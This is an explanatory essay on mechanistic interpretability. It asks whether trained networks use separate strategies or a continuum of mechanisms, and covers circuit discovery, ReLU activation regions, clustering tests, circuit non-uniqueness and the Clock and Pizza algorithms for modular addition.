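# Do neural networks use discrete strategies or a continuum of mechanisms?

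## What would count as a network using separate strategies?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network can still process different inputs in different ways. A network that adds numbers might use one procedure for every sum. It might also look up small sums in a stored table and compute large ones by a general method, or run both and combine the results. Which description fits real networks is an open question in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a separate strategy.

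### Networks, features and circuits

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The outputs are called activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. Much of the evidence on strategies comes from transformers, the design behind current language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that is the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream.

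Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both read from this sum and add to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and many heads run in parallel in each layer. MLP layers use neurons to process each position separately. Because every component adds to the same sum, the design allows several mechanisms to act on one input.

Individual neurons are poor units for explaining a network, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report that attention heads and whole layers are little better, and ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". The usual candidates are features, which are patterns of activation that stand for one recognisable property of the input or one intermediate result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*,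 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million features. They then traced how the features affected one another on single prompts. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

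A chain like this is a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a behaviour. A mechanism is a set of network parts that together turn some property of the input into an effect on the output. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component's activity to see what depends on it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They also found a shortcut to "Austin" operating alongside the two-step route. The case shows that two mechanisms can act on one input, but not how often this happens, because their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

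Activation patching is a common way to replace a component's activity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into three runs. The first uses the original prompt, and the second uses an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other. Putting the altered value into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting the original value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

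A strategy is a mechanism or combination of mechanisms that is enough to answer a whole class of inputs and that a person could describe as one procedure. Strategies matter to auditors, the people who judge whether a model is safe to use, because auditors can only examine a sample of inputs. If a network has three strategies and an auditor has studied all three, then any new input will use one that the auditor has already studied. The same sample supports a much weaker conclusion if the network assembles a new combination of parts for each input. Sharkey and colleagues count monitoring for dangerous cognition and predicting behaviour in unseen situations among the goals of interpretability. Pursuing either goal means assuming that the mechanisms a network uses in the future will resemble the ones researchers have already found.

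### Four pictures of how computation varies

Call what a network actually does, step by step, on one particular input its per-input computation. A rough formula helps to compare the ways in which this could vary. Suppose that the output on an input x is

output(x) = w₁(x)·m₁(x) + w₂(x)·m₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)·mₙ(x)

where each m is the contribution of one mechanism and each w is how heavily that mechanism counts on that input. Real networks are less additive than this, because later layers respond to earlier ones in nonlinear ways.

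With separate modes, n is small and exactly one w is nonzero on any given input. In a weighted blend, n is also small, but all the mechanisms act on every input and only the w's vary. With many small parts, n is large, perhaps in the thousands or millions, and each input activates its own subset of narrow mechanisms. A continuous family has no natural list of mechanisms. The computation changes smoothly from input to input, and the observer imposes any boundaries.

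A network that used 20 of its 1,000 small mechanisms on each input could combine them in about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways. An auditor might be able to list the mechanisms but could not list every combination.

| Picture | What happens when an experimenter ablates one mechanism | What many inputs look like side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modes | One group of inputs fails and the rest are unaffected | Clear groups, with few inputs in between |
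| Weighted blend | Almost every input suffers, by varying amounts | The same few mechanisms everywhere, in proportions that shade into one another |
| Many small parts | A small, scattered set of inputs suffers | Inputs share some parts and differ in others, and new inputs keep bringing in new parts |
| Continuous family | The result depends on where the experimenter draws the mechanism's edge | Gradual change along any path between inputs, with groups that shift when the sample or method changes |

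An experimenter needs both kinds of observation. Clear groups may only reflect groups in the inputs. For example, a test set of English and French sentences can cluster by language even if one mechanism handles both. Ablation guards against that mistake, but it can make a mechanism the network normally uses look unnecessary, because networks often contain redundant pathways that compensate when a component is disabled.

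### Inputs, training runs and training time

All four pictures concern variation across inputs within one trained network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such variation. The researchers divided single tasks into variants, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A circuit from one variant accounted for the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs they tested.

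Variation across training runs doesn't show that any single network uses separate strategies. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights can reach different solutions. Suppose that five of ten such networks learned method P, the other five learned method Q, and each applied its method to every input. There would be two strategies across the ten networks, but each network would use only one.

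A network can also pass through different solutions during a single training run. In grokking, accuracy on unseen data rises suddenly, long after the network has fitted its training data, and a new solution may have replaced an old one. Even then, the finished network might still handle some inputs the old way, so only tests on the finished network can show whether it uses one solution or both.

### A smooth formula that looks like a switch

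Within one network, the difference between switching and blending can be a matter of degree. Take two mechanisms, A and B, and let the output be

g·A + (1 − g)·B, with g = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)).

Here z is some property of the input whose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The gate g is the share of the output that comes from A, and the constant β sets how steeply that share rises with z.

With β = 1, g ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73, so every output blends both mechanisms, and ablating either one removes at least a quarter of the weight behind every answer. With β = 50, g rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as z moves from −0.044 to 0.044. Only about 4% of inputs fall in that range, and the rest draw nearly all of their output from one mechanism. An experimenter who sampled a hundred inputs would see two groups with perhaps four inputs between them, and would reasonably report separate modes.

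Yet the formula is the same in both cases. The gate lies between 0.1 and 0.9 whenever |z| is below (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β, so for any β above 2.2 the fraction of mixed inputs is also about 2.2/β. That gives 44% at β = 5 and 22% at β = 10. No value of β separates a blend from a switch, and the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 are a convention. The fraction of mixed inputs is more informative than the label "discrete" or "continuous".

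The choice of inputs matters as much as the gate. At β = 5, nearly half of the evenly spaced inputs are mixtures. If an auditor tested only inputs with z close to −1 or 1, the same network would show shares of about 0.007 and 0.993 and look like a clean switch, so the auditor would miss the mixtures in between.

### Why ReLU networks are discrete in a trivial sense

Many networks have a built-in discreteness that has little to do with strategies. Their neurons often use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. For all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern, the network computes a single affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of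 inputs that share a pattern an activation region. Each region is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon without dents.

There are finitely many of these regions. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives an upper bound of k^N for a network with N hidden neurons, where k is the number of straight pieces in the nonlinear function (2 for ReLU). Counting each region as a strategy is too loose a criterion, because every ReLU network would then have a finite list of strategies and use exactly one for each input, even a network with random weights that had never learned anything.

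The list would also be useless, because of its length. For one hidden layer of m neurons and inputs made of n numbers, Hanin and Rolnick give the number of regions, for weights in general position, as

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. The sum is roughly mⁿ/n! when m is much larger than n, and 2^m when m is no larger than n. Two neurons cut a flat plane of inputs into 4 regions, three neurons cut it into 7, and a hundred into 5,051. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, and for inputs of that size a hundred neurons give 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

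Hanin and Rolnick use "surprisingly few" in their title relative to a theoretical maximum that grows exponentially with the number of layers. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat slices through the input space. The count was about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. A network of 60 neurons would therefore have about 1,800 regions on one two-dimensional slice of the 784-dimensional input space.

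*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) found that, in several image classifiers, almost every region held at most one training example, so listing the regions that matter would amount to listing the inputs.

Crossing the border between two neighbouring regions changes little. The network's function is continuous, so the regions agree along the border, and typically a single neuron switches on or off there. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Gradually changing one image into another therefore takes a large network through many small changes. A ReLU network counts as discrete at the level of single regions but comes close to a continuous family along such a path.

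### Grouping the regions

If single regions are too fine to serve as strategies, groups of them might work instead. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed treating a group of nearby polytopes with similar linear functions as the basic unit of meaning in a network. It gives each polytope a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which neurons in a chosen run of layers are on. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ. It indicates how different the two linear functions are on average, provided no neuron has unusually large weights.

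The researchers ran HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, on the activations of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT2-small, an early language model. Most of the clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA letters. They then clustered tokens in GPT2-small by the Hamming distance between spline codes. Early layers grouped "http" with "https", while later layers grouped different terms for patients in medical trials. The on/off pattern alone, without the size of any activation, was enough to sort inputs by meaning.

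Other results were more mixed. Polytope boundaries were only slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The paper's prediction that a classifier's answer would change where boundaries are dense held only partly. Some directions in activation space kept roughly the same meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, so at least part of what a network represents does not depend on which polytope an input falls in.

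He and colleagues obtained even cleaner groups. For VGG-18, an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, a simple clustering of the on/off codes matched the correct digit 99.95% of the time, compared with only 70% for another design, DenseNet-28. However, such clusters are weak evidence of separate strategies, because separate modes and a continuous family of mechanisms would both treat similar inputs similarly. Images of the same digit resemble one another, so they would take similar paths even through a network that had one procedure for all ten digits.

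*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) regions without hard borders. Each region has a centre μ and a few directions W along which activations vary around it, so an activation x in the region is approximately μ + Wz, where z is now a short list of coordinates. Every activation belongs to all the regions, in degrees that add up to one. For two regions of equal shape and weight, the degree of membership follows the same S-shaped curve as the gate g.

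This model has a discrete part (which region an activation is in) and a continuous part (where in the region it lies). It is useful in practice, since steering a language model toward the centre of a region usually worked better than steering with features from the leading alternative method. But the researchers set the number of regions themselves, at about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000. With more regions, most of Gemma's became narrow, centring on a single word. Llama's stayed mostly broad and covered themes such as films or emotions, with one theme often spread over several neighbouring regions. These results don't show that any one number of regions is the true one. Knowing which region an activation lies in is also less informative than knowing what the network then does with it.

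### The level of description

One objection to the question is that the number of strategies in a network depends on how finely one describes it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 using one pathway that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit exactly. At the level of pathways, this is a blend of two mechanisms. At the level of features, it looks more like many small parts, since the last digit depends on a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and other sums need other features. Someone interested only in the task as a whole could also say, without contradicting either description, that the model has one strategy for addition.

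Studying a network at a different level of detail can also change the conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, which many researchers would take as a sign of different mechanisms. But tests of what the circuits computed gave no reliable evidence of more than one mechanism. Connections specific to one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so specialisation could still exist at those finer levels.

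Fixing the level does not guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions that were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and that several algorithms could match its internal activity equally well. So finding more than one explanation for a network does not prove that it uses more than one strategy.

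Tests at a given level can find separate mechanisms in some cases and a single one in others, according to evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues. The objection would be fatal if the result were always the same. The researchers trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorised pairing. In six of the trained models, ablation showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same procedure that had found one mechanism behind the copying circuits found that these groups differed in both structure and function.

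Researchers who claim that a network uses separate strategies should specify whether they mean separate activation regions, features, connections, whole components, or procedures that the components carry out together. The claim that a model has two strategies for answering a prompt is too vague to test. A testable claim about components would be that ablating one group of attention heads ruins the copied answers but spares the memorised ones, and ablating another group does the reverse.

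## How can separate mechanisms be told apart from a continuum?

Before ablating a mechanism to see which inputs fail, an experimenter needs a candidate mechanism and a candidate group of inputs. One way to find them is to record how much each part of the network contributed to the output for each input, measure how much these contributions differ between inputs, and look for gaps that divide the inputs into groups. The experimenter then checks whether data with no groups would show gaps just as large, and intervenes on the network to see whether the groups depend on different parts.

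### Describing inputs by attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much one component or connection contributed to the output on one input. Activation patching measures this contribution directly by swapping in a value from an altered prompt. But it takes a separate run for every connection, and even GPT2-small has more than 30,000 connections.

Most researchers therefore approximate the effect of patching each connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the connections together. The estimate is inaccurate where the output responds nonlinearly, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

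Each input is now represented by a list of scores, one per connection. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gave a connection a 1 if it belonged to the smallest set that accounted for 99% of an input's total attribution, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped the inputs with k-means, which divides points into k groups so that each point lies close to its group's centre. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ranked the connections for each input and compared the rankings. They also compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

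These choices limit what later steps can find. For example, using only ones and zeros discards the proportions in a weighted blend, so a blend can look like a single uniform group.

### Why a successful split proves little

Splitting data into pieces can remove most of the variance even when the data contain no groups. For example, a large number of points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. Splitting them at the midpoint leaves a variance of (1/2)²/12, or 1/48, within each half, which is 75% less. Splitting them into k equal pieces leaves 1/(12k²) within each piece, so three pieces remove 89% of the variance and ten remove 99%.

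Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein (2018) point out in *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster* that most clustering algorithms will divide a single bell-shaped cloud of data into several clusters. They recommend testing whether the data contain groups before running such an algorithm.

The silhouette score is a common way to judge a split. *A Proposed Method for Assessing Cluster Heterogeneity* (2020) describes it as comparing a point's average distance a to the rest of its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group. The usual formula is (b − a)/max(a, b), which is close to 1 for a point deep inside a distinct group and 0 for a point on a border. For the evenly spread points cut in half, the average is 0.63, which looks fairly good. The silhouette also needs at least two groups, so it can never show that there is only one.

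The gap statistic does allow that answer. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the data with a null model, meaning artificial data that have no clusters. The formula is

Gap(k) = E*[log W_k] − log W_k

where W_k is the total spread within the k groups and E* is the average over many artificial datasets, often points scattered uniformly over a box that encloses the real ones. The original rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k+1) minus a margin for sampling error. In the example, the artificial data also lose 75% of their variance when cut in half. The gap does not grow, and the rule reports one group.

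Hartigan's dip test, introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985), checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It uses the curve that gives, for each value, the fraction of data points at or below it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between this curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The p-value is the chance that a sample of the same size from a uniform distribution would have a larger dip. In large samples, the uniform is the single-peaked distribution most easily mistaken for a multi-peaked one, so the test is conservative about reporting more than one peak.

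The table compares the evenly spread points with points in two narrow clumps, half between 0 and 0.1 and half between 0.9 and 1. The values are for very large samples.

| Measure | Evenly spread | Two clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Variance removed by splitting in two | 75% | 99.6% |
| Average silhouette | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Rise in the gap statistic from k = 1 to k = 2 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Dip | 0 | 0.22 |

### Choosing the null model

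Real data are harder than this, and small choices in a test can reverse its answer. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, generated 100 datasets of points spread evenly over a square. The original gap rule correctly reported one group in 99 of them, but a common alternative, which picks the number of groups with the largest gap, was correct in only 11. The original rule can also miss real groups. On data from three broad groups in five dimensions, it found all three in 69 datasets out of 100 and reported a single group in 14.

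Pérez-Reche also ran SigClust, a test whose null model is a single Gaussian cloud. It rejected the null for 73 of the 100 evenly filled squares. These rejections were correct because the points were not Gaussian, but the squares contained no groups. Rejecting a null model rules out only that model, so it does not show that the data form groups. This is a serious problem for attribution scores, because scores for neighbouring connections tend to rise and fall together. Inputs that varied smoothly along a curve would not fill a box uniformly, so a test could reject a uniform null model even if the inputs formed no groups.

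The dip test works only on one-dimensional data. For data with more dimensions, Adolfsson and colleagues describe applying it either to the distances between all pairs of points or to the data's values along the direction of greatest variation. Counting peaks in the distances can be misleading because, as *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) notes, the peaks are not themselves clusters. Two groups produce one peak of short distances within groups and another of long distances between them, but three groups that are equally far apart also produce two peaks.

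*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) uses the dip test in the way that best fits this question. It takes only the members of two clusters that an algorithm has already found, and tests whether one variable has a gap between the clusters or a continuum. A single peak is weak evidence for a continuum, because a small sample or a badly chosen variable can hide a gap. A significant result also does not measure how wide the gap is. With enough inputs, the test would reject a single peak even for the shallowest gate in the earlier example, where every output was a blend, because slightly more inputs fall near the ends of the gate's range than in its middle.

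### Confirming groups by intervention

Groups that pass these tests are groups of descriptions, and may not correspond to separate mechanisms. Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) report that different signals can be cleanly separated in the joint activity of many neurons even when the individual neurons form a continuum of mixed responses. An experimenter has to change parts of a network to find out whether two groups of inputs depend on different parts.

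The usual measure is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside a circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour of interest, often as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. C is the circuit, G is the full model, and the empty circuit ∅ is the model with every component set to its value on an altered prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full model and falls below 0 when it scores lower than the empty circuit.

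The formula gives erratic values when the denominator is close to zero, which happens on prompts where the full model barely favours the right answer. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 connections missed the ideal value of 1 by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80 because dividing by a tiny number magnified a modest error. Anyone who sorts individual inputs by faithfulness could mistake such cases for a separate group.

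A transfer test takes the circuit found on one set of inputs and measures its faithfulness on another. For variants i and j of a task, the shortfall is the faithfulness on j of j's own circuit minus the faithfulness on j of i's circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than resampling the test inputs could explain. Each pair of variants then has three possible outcomes:

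- Transfer works both ways (43 of the 136 pairs tested), so the pair gives no sign of different mechanisms.
- Transfer works one way (86 pairs). One mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may share some parts.
- Transfer works neither way (7 pairs), which is the best evidence for different mechanisms.

The most common outcome was therefore ambiguous. Testing a graded series of task variants is more informative than testing a pair. If the mechanisms are separate, the variants should fall into groups, with circuits that transfer freely within a group and fail outside it. In a continuum, transfer should weaken steadily as the variants grow less alike. This happened in the language model Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers moved the item they asked about further along a list.

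### What creates false clusters and what hides real ones

The choice of prompts can create false clusters. Researchers often write prompts from a few templates, changing only the names or numbers, and Wu and colleagues found that prompts from different templates formed separate clusters with almost no overlap between circuits. This could reflect separate mechanisms, or just a lack of prompts that fall between the templates. Clusters are better evidence of separate mechanisms if they appear within one template or persist when the experimenter adds intermediate wordings.

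Turning scores into ones and zeros can also create a gap that isn't in the scores themselves, depending on where the cut-off falls. Suppose a hundred connections gradually become more important as some property of the input rises from 0 to 1. If their scores all cross the cut-off when the property is near 0.5, the lists change from all zeros to all ones, and a smooth change looks like a switch. If the scores cross at evenly spaced points, the lists change one entry at a time and no gap appears.

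Fixing the number of groups in advance is a third source of apparent separation, because k-means with k = 3 returns three groups from any data. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* set k to the number of known variants in its single-task tests because the gap statistic split those data too finely. The number of clusters in those tests is therefore an assumption, and the researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses. As a control, they randomly divided the inputs into the same number of groups and found a circuit for each, to show how much structure splitting alone can produce.

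Most methods average attribution scores over all inputs before choosing a circuit, which hides real differences between mechanisms. The same researchers mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts that asked what a certain box contained, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box prompts, and the box circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two tasks needed different parts of the model. Yet the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, matching or beating both specialised circuits. High faithfulness on a mixed set of inputs is therefore no evidence that one mechanism handles them all.

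Noise in the scores can fill the gaps between groups. Two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread show two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the scores vary from input to input in GPT2-small. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean for exact scores, and often exceeded the mean for EAP's approximate scores.

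Some of the variation in the exact scores may reflect the different strategies that researchers are looking for. If a connection acts like a switch, with the same effect on 80% of inputs and none on the rest, the standard deviation of its scores is half the mean. The same is true if its effect varies along a continuum, spread evenly from 0.13 to 1.87 times the average. Researchers therefore need to report the whole distribution of scores as well as its spread.

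Noise in the estimates carries over into the circuits. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the same prompts, the resulting circuits overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Better estimates would help to some extent. When Wu and colleagues replaced EAP-IG's equal weighting of steps with weights based on how far each activation moved at each step, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

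### When several circuits explain one behaviour

Even perfect measurement might not identify a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in the network that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

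The network did not have 85 strategies. It has 18 connections, so the 85 circuits are heavily overlapping selections from one computation.

Circuits for the same task can also differ almost completely. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". They searched for one circuit and then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. With everything else set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. Over 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

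Chen and colleagues explain this by how contributions add up. Thirty connections have about a billion subsets, so if the subsets' total effects on a single score all lie between −10 and 10, at least two must differ by less than a ten-millionth. Because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one, many subsets with slightly different totals give the same answer.

They argue that the alternative circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup components, which stay mostly inactive until the main ones are ablated. But their ablation results make it hard to see the first two circuits as independent strategies. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the network, unless silenced, interferes with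 the second circuit.

Low overlap between two circuits is poor evidence that they are separate strategies. If both succeed on every input, they may be two descriptions of one strategy, even if they share few connections. Better evidence of two strategies is that each circuit fails on inputs where the other succeeds, which can happen even when they share many connections. The number of strategies found also depends on how the researchers define the task. Chen and colleagues found three connections that alone gave the right name 87% of the time, and no search that excluded all three found a good circuit for the whole task. When they split the task by the order in which the names appear, they found good circuits for each order without using any of the three connections.

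Méloux and colleagues allow that non-uniqueness might be peculiar to toy networks, but the GPT-2 results count against this. One could also reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for inputs that researchers have tested, but two circuits that agree on those inputs may disagree on new inputs, which an auditor needs to know about.

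A more promising reply is to use stricter criteria. When Chen and colleagues used edge pruning and required circuits only to give the right answer, the two least similar circuits had a Jaccard index of 6%. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the index rose to 34%. They attribute the increase to connections that serve the model's output in general rather than this task, so the greater overlap may not bring researchers closer to a single mechanism for the task.

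There may also be no criterion that singles out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use either. Two circuits for the same behaviour, however, are not guaranteed to make the same predictions in every case.

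## Do networks learn one algorithm or several for modular addition?

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, for example, p is 12 and 8 + 6 = 2. A network trained on the task receives two numbers, a and b, and assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest logit. There are only p² possible inputs, so researchers can test a small network on all of them.

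Researchers still disagree about whether networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm or several. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that some networks learn the Clock, an algorithm known from earlier work, while others learn a new one, the Pizza. In 2025, overlapping groups of researchers argued in two papers that the networks all share one algorithm.

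### Two ways to add angles

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. The network represents the number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30° and the numbers are spaced like the hours on a clock face.

The Clock adds the two angles, using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

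sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then compares the resulting point with the position of each c, which gives the logit

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For 8 and 6, the angles 240° and 180° add to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do but ReLU neurons cannot do directly.

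The Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so it lies at half the angle the network needs, or directly opposite. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210° and that of 1 and 1 is at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2, and doubling either angle gives 60°. In general, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices.

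Doubling an angle takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. For 8 and 6, a simple version of this recipe gives 63° instead of 60°, which is still closest to 2. Ignoring such small errors, the logit is

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Unless this distance is zero, the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin.

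| Pair (p = 12, w = 30°) | Right answer | Factor | Lead over the next answer, Clock | Lead over the next answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 11 and 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on opposite pairs such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because these pairs all have the centre of the circle as their midpoint but can have different sums.

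Networks use several circles with different frequencies and add up the logits. With p = 59 and a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.994 against 1 for the right one. The wrong answers that score highest differ between frequencies, so adding the logits widens the gap between the right answer and the others. Using several circles also helps the Pizza algorithm, which is weak when the two inputs are opposite each other on a circle, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

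### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers with p = 59 on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it always weighted both numbers equally and could not use attention to multiply.

"The Clock and the Pizza" proposes two metrics to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the representation of a with how it responds to small changes in that of b. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two representations, so the responses should be identical and the score should be 100%, while the Clock should score lower.

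Distance irrelevance is a test for the Pizza's extra factor. It compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b and among all pairs. The metric is the average standard deviation within the same-difference groups, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as expected if the network uses the Pizza.

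| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three leading circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Proposed algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

The researchers also tested the constant-attention network with only one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

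To study the range between these two networks, the researchers introduced an attention rate α and replaced each attention pattern M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J gives every token the same weight. Attention is therefore constant at α = 0 and ordinary at α = 1. They trained many networks with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, and these mostly became Pizzas at low rates and Clocks at high rates. Wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks, and the boundary on a plot of attention rate against width was almost a straight line. The researchers suggest that widening a network strengthens its MLP layer more than its attention. Consistent with this, after several tries they obtained a Pizza with fully ordinary attention in a network eight times the usual width.

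Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp, but they also describe it as continuous and infer that hybrids may exist, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The boundary they drew doesn't show whether networks change abruptly or gradually. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve and marks the point where the odds are even, and that point exists in both cases. They also used different cut-offs for distance irrelevance, describing Pizzas as typically below 0.4 but drawing the boundary at 0.6.

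A bigger limitation is that the diagram includes only networks whose representations form clean circles. These were 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left their algorithms for future study, so Clock and Pizza are not a complete list of algorithms even for this task.

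### Several copies in one network

Most of this evidence concerns differences between networks, but Zhong and colleagues also found variation within a single network. The constant-attention network ran several instances of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and one circle alone gave the right answer for only 32.8% of input pairs.

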